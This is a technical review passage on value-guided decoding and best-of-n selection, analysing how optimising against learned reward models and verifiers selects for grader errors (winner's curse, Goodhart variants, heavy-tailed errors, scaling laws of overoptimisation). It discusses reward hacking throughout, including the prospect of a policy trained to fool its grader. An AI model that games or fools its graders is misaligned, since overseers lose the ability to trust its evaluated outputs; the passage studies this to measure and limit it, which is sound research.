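The value model trains on partial texts that the policy wrote, and the loss weights each text in proportion to how often it appeared. Texts that never appeared get no weight, so the model's predictions for them depend entirely on how the network generalises.

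A search can quickly reach continuations that the policy rarely writes. Suppose a continuation begins with three tokens that each have a probability of 0.02 given the text before them. The policy writes this sequence about 8 times in a million, so it would appear less than once on average in 100,000 training responses to the same prompt. But all three tokens can easily be among the 50 most probable at their positions, so the search can reach the sequence in three steps if the forecasts along the way are high enough. A forecast that is much too high for such a rare sequence would hardly have affected the training loss, but it would steer the search toward it.

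PPO makes this somewhat worse because the policy changes during training. Once the policy has mostly stopped writing a certain kind of text, the value model gets few new examples of it. Its predictions for that text may become outdated, but a search that considers unlikely tokens will still use them.

The reward model can also be wrong about unfamiliar text, because the comparisons it was trained on cover only certain kinds of response. But it doesn't depend on the current policy in the same way, and a search that produces finished texts can at least score them with the reward model as a second check.

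### Retraining the value model on searched text

One remedy is to retrain the value model on responses sampled from the guided policy. *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called IVO, which doesn't need PPO. In the first round, the policy generates four responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and a value model learns to predict the final score from every partial response. In the second round, the value model guides the sampling and is then trained on the resulting responses.

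IVO uses its value model in two ways. The first multiplies the policy's probability for each likely continuation by $e^{\beta V}$ and samples from the result, so a larger $\beta$ gives the value model more influence. The second is a beam search that extends the text in blocks of several tokens and keeps the blocks with the highest values.

The first way produced a direct sign of value-model error. Liu, Li and colleagues compared IVO with three earlier methods in summarising Reddit posts. Two of these used value models trained on the unguided policy's responses, and the third applied a reward model to partial text. As the guidance grew stronger, the earlier methods' rewards rose until the KL divergence from the original policy reached about 0.4, and then fell. The fall was in the reward model's own scores, so its errors about what people prefer can't explain it. The guidance was pushing the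 text towards high forecast rewards, but the reward model's scores were lower than forecast. IVO's reward was still about 3.5 at a divergence of 0.8, where the others were below 3.2.

With beam search, retraining the value model on guided responses in a second round raised the average reward from 4.25 to 4.3 for summaries and from 2.8 to 3.1 for dialogue. A third round for dialogue added only about 0.05. The gains may come from training on less usual texts, from learning what happens when a guided policy rather than the original one finishes them, or both. These experiments don't separate the two effects.

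A value model may be useful for more than the policy it was trained on. Liu, Li and colleagues trained a value model on responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used it to guide models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The reward rose by 11.5 and 12.8 points, about the same as the 11.8 for the 3-billion-parameter model. Perhaps the value model transfers because what makes a response to an instruction good is similar across these closely related models. The gains were again measured with the reward model, so they provide little evidence about that model's error.

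To check for reward hacking, the same team had GPT-4 compare responses in the dialogue test. GPT-4 preferred IVO's response to the original policy's 77.5% of the time, against 68.5% for the best earlier value-guided method. This is better evidence than the reward alone because GPT-4 wasn't used to select the responses. But GPT-4 is also a learned grader, and it may share some of the reward model's biases.

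*MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate value model for each of several objectives, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The user sets a weight for each objective, and the decoder uses the weighted predictions to adjust the probabilities of the 15 most likely tokens. Each value model predicts the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. To produce training data, the policy generates a tree of continuations from each prompt. The training target for a partial text is the average penalised reward of all the completions in the tree that extend it. The guided policy then generates new trees for the next round.

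Helpfulness needed four rounds, harmlessness three and summaries one. Carleton and colleagues tested on 100 prompts per dataset with LLaMA-2 7B as the policy. Their guided model matched or beat models trained with PPO for the same objective. Its KL divergence from the original policy was similar to theirs, except on helpfulness, where it needed a higher one.

All of those results are reward-model scores. In the beam-search experiments, every method also returns its candidate with the highest combined reward and is then scored on that same reward. This fairly tests how well each method finds high-reward text, but it doesn't measure whether people would find the text more helpful or funnier. A method that was especially good at finding the reward models' mistakes would also score well.

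### Where a program can check the answer

Mathematics and code largely avoid this problem. When a program checks the answer, the reward closely matches the intended property, which leaves mainly the value model's error. The check is also independent of the value model, so if the value model overrates a wrong solution and the search returns it, the program still marks it wrong. When the reward is learned from preferences, the usual automatic evaluation repeats the reward model's mistakes.

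In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million reasoning traces. Given a problem and part of a solution, it predicts the probability that a small model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, will go on to reach the correct answer. For training data, they had models of four sizes write 14 solutions to each of about 45,000 problems. They cut each solution at four random points, had the small model finish it, and recorded whether the result was correct, incorrect or too long. The value model thus learns to judge partial solutions by other models too, without anyone labeling individual steps.

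The decoder searches in blocks of 4,096 tokens. It samples two next blocks from each partial solution and keeps the one with the higher value. At the end, it adds up the values of the solutions that reach each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. The value model runs only at the ends of blocks, so it adds less than 1% to the computation, much less than in PPO-MCTS.

On 120 competition problems, the small model solved 19.4% with a single attempt. With 256 attempts, the results were:

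| Method, 256 attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by the value model, no search | 43.2% |
| Value-guided search with a weighted vote | 45.7% |
| The same search with a 7B process reward model (Qwen2.5) | 40.2% |

Most of the improvement over a plain vote came from weighting the votes with the value model, before any search. Search added another 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues give the budget for the 45.7% as 256 in their results table but as 64 in their abstract. In the last row, the same search with a larger grader trained on step labels barely improved on a plain vote.

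With a 14-billion-parameter policy, the search's average lead over the plain vote shrank to 1.4 points, and on one of the four competitions it scored 59.6% to the vote's 67.0%. That competition has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems and may be chance. But the value model predicts whether the *small* model will succeed, so it could well underrate a difficult approach that only the larger model can finish. The training data also left out every problem that the small model never solved.

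Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *ReST-RL*, take a similar approach to code and say they chose test cases over a learned reward partly to avoid reward hacking. Their decoding method, VM-MCTS, treats each line of a program as one step, and its value model predicts the share of test cases the finished program will pass. A tree search with real test results produces the training targets, so the value model learns from the kind of exploration it will later guide. At decoding time, no tests are available, and the value model both guides the search and picks the final program.

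With 100 samples per problem, VM-MCTS raised the average score of the open model Qwen3-8B from 50.3% to 61.5% over six coding benchmarks. With an outcome verifier, best-of-100 reached 53.1% and tree search reached 53.8%. Tree search added only 0.7 points over best-of-100, so the value model seems to account for most of VM-MCTS's gain. VM-MCTS improved three other policies by 8 to 9 points.

Test cases are not a perfect gold score. Before any search, Qwen3-8B passed 82.9% of problems on the HumanEval benchmark but only 78.0% on HumanEval+, which runs more tests on the same problems. For about one problem in twenty, the model's program passed only because the original tests were too easy. Zhoubian and colleagues also list BigCodeBench both as a source of training problems and as one of the six benchmarks. Unless they kept the two sets of problems separate, part of the average reflects problems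 used in training. They consider the accuracy of value models outside the training domain understudied, and a benchmark that overlaps with the training data can't measure it.

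## Why does choosing the highest score select the grader's mistakes?

A grader can be right on average and still overrate almost every candidate that gets the highest score. Suppose its errors are random and as likely to raise a score as to lower it. The score of a randomly picked candidate is then an unbiased estimate of its quality. But high quality and an error that raises the score both help a candidate come out on top, and the top candidate usually has some of each. This holds whether the grader is a reward model, a value model or a verifier.

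This effect is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions. When several bidders estimate the worth of the same item, the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated it and so pays too much. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* applies the term to best-of-n, where each extra sample is another chance to draw a response that the grader overrates.

### Noise alone slows the gains

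Let a candidate's score be $s = q + z$, where $q$ is its quality and $z$ is noise. If the two are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of a candidate with a given score is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[q] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[q] - \mathbb{E}[z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. When quality and noise have equal variances, it is one half. If both also average zero, a score of 3 predicts a quality of 1.5 and noise of 1.5.

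When quality and noise both have variance 1, the best of 100 samples has an average score of 3.5 and an average quality of 1.8. The best of 1,000 has an average score of 4.6 and an average quality of 2.3, so both the overestimate and the quality grow with $n$. With a much noisier grader, whose noise has nine times the variance of quality, the best of 100 has an average score of 7.9 and an average quality of only 0.8, which is still better than the average of 0 for a random pick.

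The fraction stays above zero however noisy the grader is, so expected quality rises whenever the score does. Gao and colleagues, who give this formula, point out that simple noise therefore can't explain why the gold score eventually fell in their experiments.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Anyone who knows the two variances can shrink the winner's score to a realistic estimate. But if the noise is the same for every candidate, the correction shrinks all the scores by the same factor, so their order and the winner stay the same.

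### Quality falls when wrong answers have the wider spread

Now suppose that half of the candidates are correct, and that their scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while the wrong candidates' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The grader scores correct answers higher on average, as it should. The table shows the chance that a candidate with a given score is correct, both for this grader and for one whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

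| Score | Wrong answers have spread 2 | Both groups have spread 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 38% |
| 1 | 69% | 62% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% |
| 3 | 45% | 92% |
| 4 | 14% | 97% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 99% |

In the middle column, the chance that an answer is correct peaks at about 70% at a score of 1.3, then falls sharply. A score of 5 is four standard deviations above the average for correct answers but only two and a half above the average for wrong ones. Wrong answers are therefore about 65 times as common as correct ones at that score, even though correct answers score higher on average.

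A real grader could plausibly behave like this. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem tend to resemble one another and probably resemble the correct solutions in the grader's training data. Wrong solutions vary more, from obvious nonsense to a polished argument with one hidden error, and some may be unlike anything in that data.

The spread matters little while $n$ is small. If we show the uneven grader one correct and one wrong candidate, it scores the correct one higher 67% of the time. A grader with a spread of 1.58 for both groups does exactly as well on that test. Here is how often each one's best-of-n winner is correct:

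| Samples | Wrong answers have the wider spread | Equal spreads of 1.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 59% | 59% |
| 3 | 59% | 63% |
| 10 | 47% | 73% |
| 100 | 11% | 84% |

With one or two samples, the results are too similar to tell the graders apart. With ten, the uneven grader does slightly worse than picking at random, and with a hundred it is almost always wrong.

*ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves a general version of this. A grader's ROC curve plots the share of correct answers that pass against the share of wrong answers that pass, for every possible pass mark. The shape of this curve determines how accurate best-of-n is on a given problem. The area under the curve is the grader's accuracy on pairs, which is 67% for both graders above. But with many samples, nearly all the winners have extreme scores, so the accuracy of best-of-n depends on the corner of the curve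 where the pass mark is so high that almost nothing passes. The paper concludes that accuracy at high compute generally can't be predicted from accuracy at low compute, and reports consistent results from experiments with Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems.

They also study rejection sampling, which keeps drawing candidates until one scores above a threshold. It does better than best-of-n for the same compute, but with unlimited compute both methods reach the same accuracy. Switching to rejection sampling therefore doesn't avoid the mistakes of a grader that is wrong about the texts it scores highest.

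### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and the two examples so far match two of them. Gao and colleagues apply all four to reward models.

In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest score also selects for noise in the score. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

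In extremal Goodhart, the relation between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. Suppose that longer answers are always better within a reward model's training data. The model learns to reward length, and the search then finds answers much longer than any in the data, where extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to be the main cause of the fall in their gold scores. *Embedded Agency* points out that extremal Goodhart is harder to foresee than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply once optimisation leaves the familiar range. The uneven grader shows the same pattern, since a higher score indicates a better answer up to 1.3 and a worse one after that.

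Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to use length as a sign of quality, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in an experiment, with smaller gains than the score suggests. Best-of-n is partly protected because it only chooses among answers the policy wrote, so choosing by length still helps if the policy's longer answers are more informative. A token-by-token search is less protected because it can increase length directly.

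The last kind, adversarial Goodhart, requires something that manipulates the proxy. In 2022, Gao and colleagues didn't expect to see it because they considered their GPT-3-series models too weak for such strategies. They warned that their results might not hold for models capable of it. Best-of-n would readily select the output of a policy that had learned in training to fool the grader, though it doesn't cause a policy to try this.

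### Heavy-tailed errors wipe out the gains

Noise can do more damage than the regression formula predicts if it isn't normal. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential function as the error gets larger. When a score is the sum of quality and error, the tails determine how much of a very high score is likely to come from each. If both are normal with equal variances, a score of 10 most likely consists of about 5 from each. If only the error has a heavy tail, the same score most likely consists of an error of about 10 and ordinary quality.

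Kwa and colleagues prove this for selection by a threshold $t$, which is close to what best-of-n does when $n$ is large. Quality and error have to be independent, and the error's tail has to be sufficiently heavier than the tail of quality. Then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[q \mid q + z \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[q]$$

With a high enough threshold, the selected texts are no better than random ones. If the error's tails instead thin out faster than an exponential, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the selected texts grows without limit as the threshold rises.

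El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach a similar result in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). In their model, normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of quality, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores. The two results are consistent because quality first rises with the score, then falls back towards the average as errors account for more of the score. In neither case is selection worse than a random pick, because an error that is independent of quality is as likely to raise the score of a good text as a bad one.

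Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty that RLHF uses to keep a policy close to its reference. Suppose the reference policy produces a text with a score above 1,000 once in a billion responses, and a new policy does so once in a thousand. This adds about 1 or more to the average score, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats because the policies behave almost identically the rest of the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Best-of-n, by contrast, would need about a million samples to produce such a text once in a thousand responses, which corresponds to a divergence of 12.8 nats.

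Kwa and colleagues tested whether real graders' errors are heavy-tailed, using two open reward models of the time with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while the larger one's were ambiguous. The team then used an optimiser to search for token strings that the larger model overrated. The best string scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average and was extremely improbable under the chat model. Using it in 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by about 0.02.

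This is decent evidence against heavy tails in those two models. But 16,000 samples will probably miss an error that occurs once in a million responses, and a tree search can reach text that rare. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that the optimiser covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

Gao and colleagues saw quality fall with more optimisation, although the theory seems to predict that more optimisation keeps helping if reward models have light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that the errors aren't independent of quality, and they give an example in which this dependence causes the problem without heavy tails. Quality is normally distributed around 0 with a spread of 1. The grader scores responses with quality below −1 or above 1 without error, but its scores for the rest have normal noise with a spread of 2. The grader is unbiased at every level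 of quality, yet the highest scores go to middling responses with large positive errors, and the average quality of the selected responses approaches 0 as optimisation increases.

In that example, the selected texts are as good as random ones. Selection does worse than that only if large positive errors fall mainly on bad texts, as they do for the uneven grader. Kwa and colleagues suggest that policies pushed towards high-error text may activate features that the reward model scores highly and people dislike. They call for research into why this text is bad, since a grader whose errors were unrelated to people's preferences might not cause such a fall in quality.

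### Must quality peak and then fall?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* contains a theorem with the title "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". To follow it, rank all the policy's responses by proxy score and let $u$ be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The winner of best-of-n has an average position of $n/(n+1)$, or 0.91 for ten samples and 0.99 for a hundred. If $\bar{q}(u)$ is the average quality of responses at position $u$, the winner's expected quality is

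$$f(n) = \int_0^1 \bar{q}(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ shifts smoothly towards the top of the ranking. By the theorem, $f$ either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point, so quality may keep improving, keep getting worse, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Despite the title, the theorem allows searches in which reward hacking never occurs. The paper uses the predictable shape of $f$ in HedgeTune, its method for choosing $n$.

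The stated conditions are too weak for that conclusion, however. They require the true reward to be bounded and non-negative, but don't restrict how average quality varies along the ranking. Suppose quality is normal with mean 0 and spread 1, and the grader measures it perfectly except for one bug: one response in a thousand, whatever its quality, gets 10 extra points. (Cutting quality off at six spreads from the mean and adding a constant would satisfy the theorem's conditions and change almost nothing.)

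| Samples | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.3 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 |

With 100 samples, the pool usually contains no response with the bonus, and the best response gets the highest score. With 3,000, it contains about three, and one of them nearly always scores highest, even though they are of ordinary quality. With 100,000, it contains about a hundred, and the best of those scores highest. The quality of the chosen response therefore rises, falls and rises again as the number of samples grows.

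The paper also derives a test for the four cases from the slope of $\bar{q}$ at the two ends of the ranking. If quality rises at both ends, the test predicts steady improvement. In this example, quality rises with the score at both ends but drops in between, and the test misses the drop.

The conclusion holds if average quality changes direction at most once along the ranking. The uneven grader meets this condition, since a candidate's chance of being correct rises until the score reaches 1.3 and then falls. Whether a real grader meets it is an empirical question, so a developer who sees quality rise up to some $n$ and then fall can't be sure that it would keep falling at larger $n$.

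### Is there a maximum useful number of candidates?

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, propose a formula for how far to widen a search. In their model, exactly one of $n$ candidates is correct. Its quality exceeds that of the other $n-1$ by a gap $\Delta$, and the grader adds normal noise with the same spread $\sigma$ to every score. The correct candidate gets a single draw of noise, with an average of zero. The best-scoring wrong candidate has the luckiest of $n-1$ draws, which for large $n$ averages about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log(n-1)}$. Setting this bonus equal to the gap gives the largest useful pool:

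$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The limit is below 3 candidates if the gap equals the noise, about 8 if the gap is twice the noise, and about 91 if it is three times the noise. A modest improvement in the grader therefore allows a far wider search, and Dalal and colleagues advise developers to improve the grader before they widen the beam.

The model's assumptions don't imply the paper's prediction that search reduces performance for pools larger than $\hat{n}$. With a gap of twice the noise and 8 candidates, the correct one wins 71% of the time, while a random pick would find it 12.5% of the time. With 100 candidates, far above $\hat{n}$, it still wins 32% of the time, against 1% for a random pick. Since every candidate has the same noise and the correct one starts ahead, choosing the highest score finds it more often than a random pick would, however large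 the pool is.

The formula compares the average score of the correct candidate with the average of the best wrong score. When these are equal, the correct candidate still wins often. The approximation for the bonus is also too high for small pools. For seven wrong candidates, it gives 1.97 times the noise, while the true average is 1.35 times. With exact values and a gap of twice the noise, the two averages become equal at about 28 candidates rather than 8.

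Dalal and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the chance that a wrong candidate wins. The bound reaches 100% at a pool size of $\hat{n}$. No probability can exceed 100%, so the bound gives no information about larger pools. They describe $\hat{n}$ as a conservative limit and say that search may continue to help beyond it. That reading fits the mathematics better than the prediction of a decline does.

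Even the drop from 71% to 32% comes from assuming that only one candidate is correct. In this model, going from 8 candidates to 100 adds 92 wrong ones. A policy that is right one time in eight would instead produce about 12 correct candidates in every 100, and noise would raise some of their scores too. With the same gap and the same noise, best-of-100 would be right more than 90% of the time. As long as the noise is normally distributed and equally large for correct and wrong candidates, a larger sample from the same policy never lowers the accuracy of best-of-n.

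The model can therefore explain why widening the search stops helping when correct steps are scarce, but not why accuracy would fall below that of a single sample, as Dalal and colleagues observed for two of their three language models when the grader was poor. Accuracy falls that low only if the grader's errors favour wrong steps, for instance by varying more among them than among correct ones.

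## How far can best-of-n be pushed before true quality falls?

In an early test on school mathematics, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had a verifier rank a language model's solutions and returned the top-scoring one. Accuracy rose as the number of solutions grew to about 400, then began to fall.

The generator and the verifier were both GPT-3 family models with 6 billion parameters. To train the verifier, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer. They attribute the fall to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The word "adversarial" is a little misleading, because the generator wasn't trained to fool the verifier. Ordinary sampling occasionally produces such solutions, and a larger sample contains more of them. They also found that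 a verifier much smaller than the generator still worked well, and they suspected that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics. A heuristic can sort typical solutions correctly and still give its highest score to an unusual wrong one.

The first 100 solutions gave most of the benefit, so the team used 100 in their other experiments. They also took a vote on the answer among several of the top-ranked solutions. This worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. The verifier's ranking was therefore still useful in the larger pool, but its first choice was less reliable.

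### Putting n on a scale

Going from 1 sample to 16 changes the output far more than going from 1,001 to 1,016, so $n$ is an awkward measure of optimisation pressure. Researchers usually convert it to KL divergence. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case in which a decoder keeps sampling until it gets a response from some chosen set. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's probability, so requiring a response from the top thousandth gives a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Best-of-1,000 has a lower divergence, 5.9 nats, because its winner can fall a little below the top thousandth.

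The formula for best-of-n follows from the winner's position $u$ in the ranking by score, which has density $n u^{n-1}$, while an ordinary sample is equally likely to come from any position. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, taken over winners:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL formula does not depend on the grader, so a good grader and a useless one give the same divergence for the same $n$. KL therefore measures how hard the search selects, but not whether it selects for anything worthwhile.

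The formula gives an upper limit on the divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) disproved the common claim that it is exact, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also lists it as a bound. If a model can write only two equally likely responses, best-of-n almost always returns the better one once $n$ is large. The divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 at $n = 1{,}000$. The formula is accurate when the sample rarely contains the same response twice, which is reasonable to assume for long answers but less so for two-word ones.

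### A curve that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured the whole curve in 2022, using their 6-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. They ran best-of-n on a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, using proxy reward models of different sizes, and recorded the average gold score of the winners. They set the original policy's average score to zero. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

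$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each proxy. The square root is a natural choice of scale, because the highest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations above the mean. For 16 draws this gives 1.9, and the exact value is 1.8. If scores are normal and the grader is perfect, quality therefore rises almost in a straight line with $d$. In the fitted law, $a$ is the initial slope and $b$ determines how quickly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between $a$ and the slope of the proxy score as regressional Goodhart, and most of $b$ as extremal Goodhart.

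Setting the derivative $a - 2bd$ to zero gives the peak:

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = \frac{a^2}{4b^2}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

The gain peaks at the distance $d = a/2b$, although one caption in the paper mistakenly gives the equivalent of this as the maximum score. The gain returns to zero at $d = a/b$, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak.

The next table applies the law to two invented graders. The stronger has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, and the weaker has $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.3$.

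| Samples | KL in nats | $d$ | Gain, stronger grader | Gain, weaker grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.17 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.47 |

With the stronger grader, true quality peaks at about 1,400 samples, but 16 samples already give 79% of the peak gain and 100 give 94%. Going past the peak does little harm, since even 60,000 samples lose only 7% of the peak. With the weaker grader, about 16 samples is the best choice, and by 60,000 the selected text is worse than a random sample. Someone who doesn't know which of the two graders they have therefore risks much more by choosing $n$ too large than too small.

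Gao and colleagues chose the law's form after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$. They then ran best-of-n up to 60,000, a fairly demanding test, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. The proxy scores rose roughly linearly with $d$, but a straight line predicted them badly, and the team found no satisfactory formula for them.

### What moves the peak

As proxies got larger, $b$ fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. If $a$ stays the same, halving $b$ doubles both the best gain and $d^*$, so the divergence at the peak is four times as large. Because divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, true quality that peaked at 16 samples would now peak at about 4,200.

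The amount of training data also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and larger proxies did not need much less data to improve. Repeating the same data barely helped. From a chance level of 0.693, the loss fell to 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, but to 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data produced higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but $a$ and $b$ varied less regularly with the amount of data than with model size.

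Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and saw almost no sign that the larger one found the grader's mistakes sooner. The larger policy started from a better score and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is weak evidence about much stronger policies, because the comparison covered only two sizes, both from the GPT-3 era.

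### Selection and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also trained the policy against the same proxies with PPO, and a slightly different law fitted those results:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

This curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Its slope is infinite at zero, so it probably doesn't hold for very small amounts of training.

True quality peaked and then fell at far higher divergences under PPO than under best-of-n. Without a penalty, PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while that of best-of-n grows only like $\log n$. Some of PPO's divergence is unrelated to the grader. Suppose training only makes the policy open every response with a word it used to choose once in a thousand times. The divergence is 6.9 nats, more than that of best-of-1,000, although the responses are no better or worse. A small change that exploits a weakness in the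 grader could do much more harm with much less divergence. A KL limit that worked well for PPO is therefore no guide to how large $n$ should be.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but it eventually reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty to PPO affected the gold score about as much as stopping training early, though the team warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

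Training can produce the same rise and fall in quality without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons. The policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the divergence increased. The PPO law fitted these results well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula for either method.

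### How much search the training data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up the question that Gao and colleagues left open, which is how the gain depends on the number of comparisons used to train the grader. They prove an upper limit on it:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold scores. The proof assumes a large pool of possible responses whose gold scores are independent draws from one normal distribution. From each comparison, the grader learns which of two responses has the higher gold score. A prompt then arrives, and each response in the pool is a suitable answer to it with probability $p$.

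The proof treats the two quantities in the minimum separately. The original policy's choice of response is independent of the gold scores, so the gold score of that response is normally distributed. Raising the average of a normal variable by $\Delta$ requires a divergence of at least $\Delta^2 / 2\sigma^2$, so a divergence of at most $K$ can raise the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second part counts the responses the grader has data on. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contains no information about other responses, so picking one of them gives only average quality. The grader can do no better than pick the best of the $2pM$ suitable responses in the data, and the expected maximum of $m$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula covers cases in which none of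 the responses in the data is worth choosing.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a grader can get close to this limit. With $M$ comparisons, it can compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and rank them completely. For large budgets, the resulting gain is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit. Noisy labels don't change the form of the result, but the grader may need many more comparisons before it holds.

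The bound levels off as $K$ grows and never decreases. In the construction that nearly reaches it, the grader's score is the expected gold score given the data, so a higher score never means lower quality on average. The theory therefore predicts where more search stops helping, but quality can fall only through some factor outside the theory, such as a grader that gives very high scores to responses on which it has little data.

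The independence assumption is also strong. In the model, learning about one response reveals nothing about any other, but a real reward model has to generalise, because nearly every candidate in best-of-n is missing from the comparisons it was trained on. The probability $p$ stands in for this generalisation, and nobody can measure $p$ directly.

### The fit, and what it implies for choosing n

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which labelled pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n at many values of $n$, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

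For the smallest proxies, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks. A line in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3% and a line in $M$ only 57.1%, so the returns to more data clearly diminish fast. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, almost as much as its square root, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of $M$. Each fit also had only ten points. The advantage of the square root was clearer for the larger proxies. When the labels were noisy, with a third differing from the exact ones, the fits for the two smaller sizes of proxy fell to about 95 or 96%. For the smallest, $\log M$ then fit slightly better than its square root.

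The team also increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the grader with 600 comparisons was trained on two prompts and the one with 300,000 on a thousand. The gains may therefore come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons, and a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts may not get the same gains.

Aouad and colleagues advise setting the KL budget in proportion to $\log(pM)$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about $\log n - 1$, so $n$ can grow roughly in proportion to $M$. But the extra samples add little. With $p$ at one half, doubling the data from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain by only 3%.

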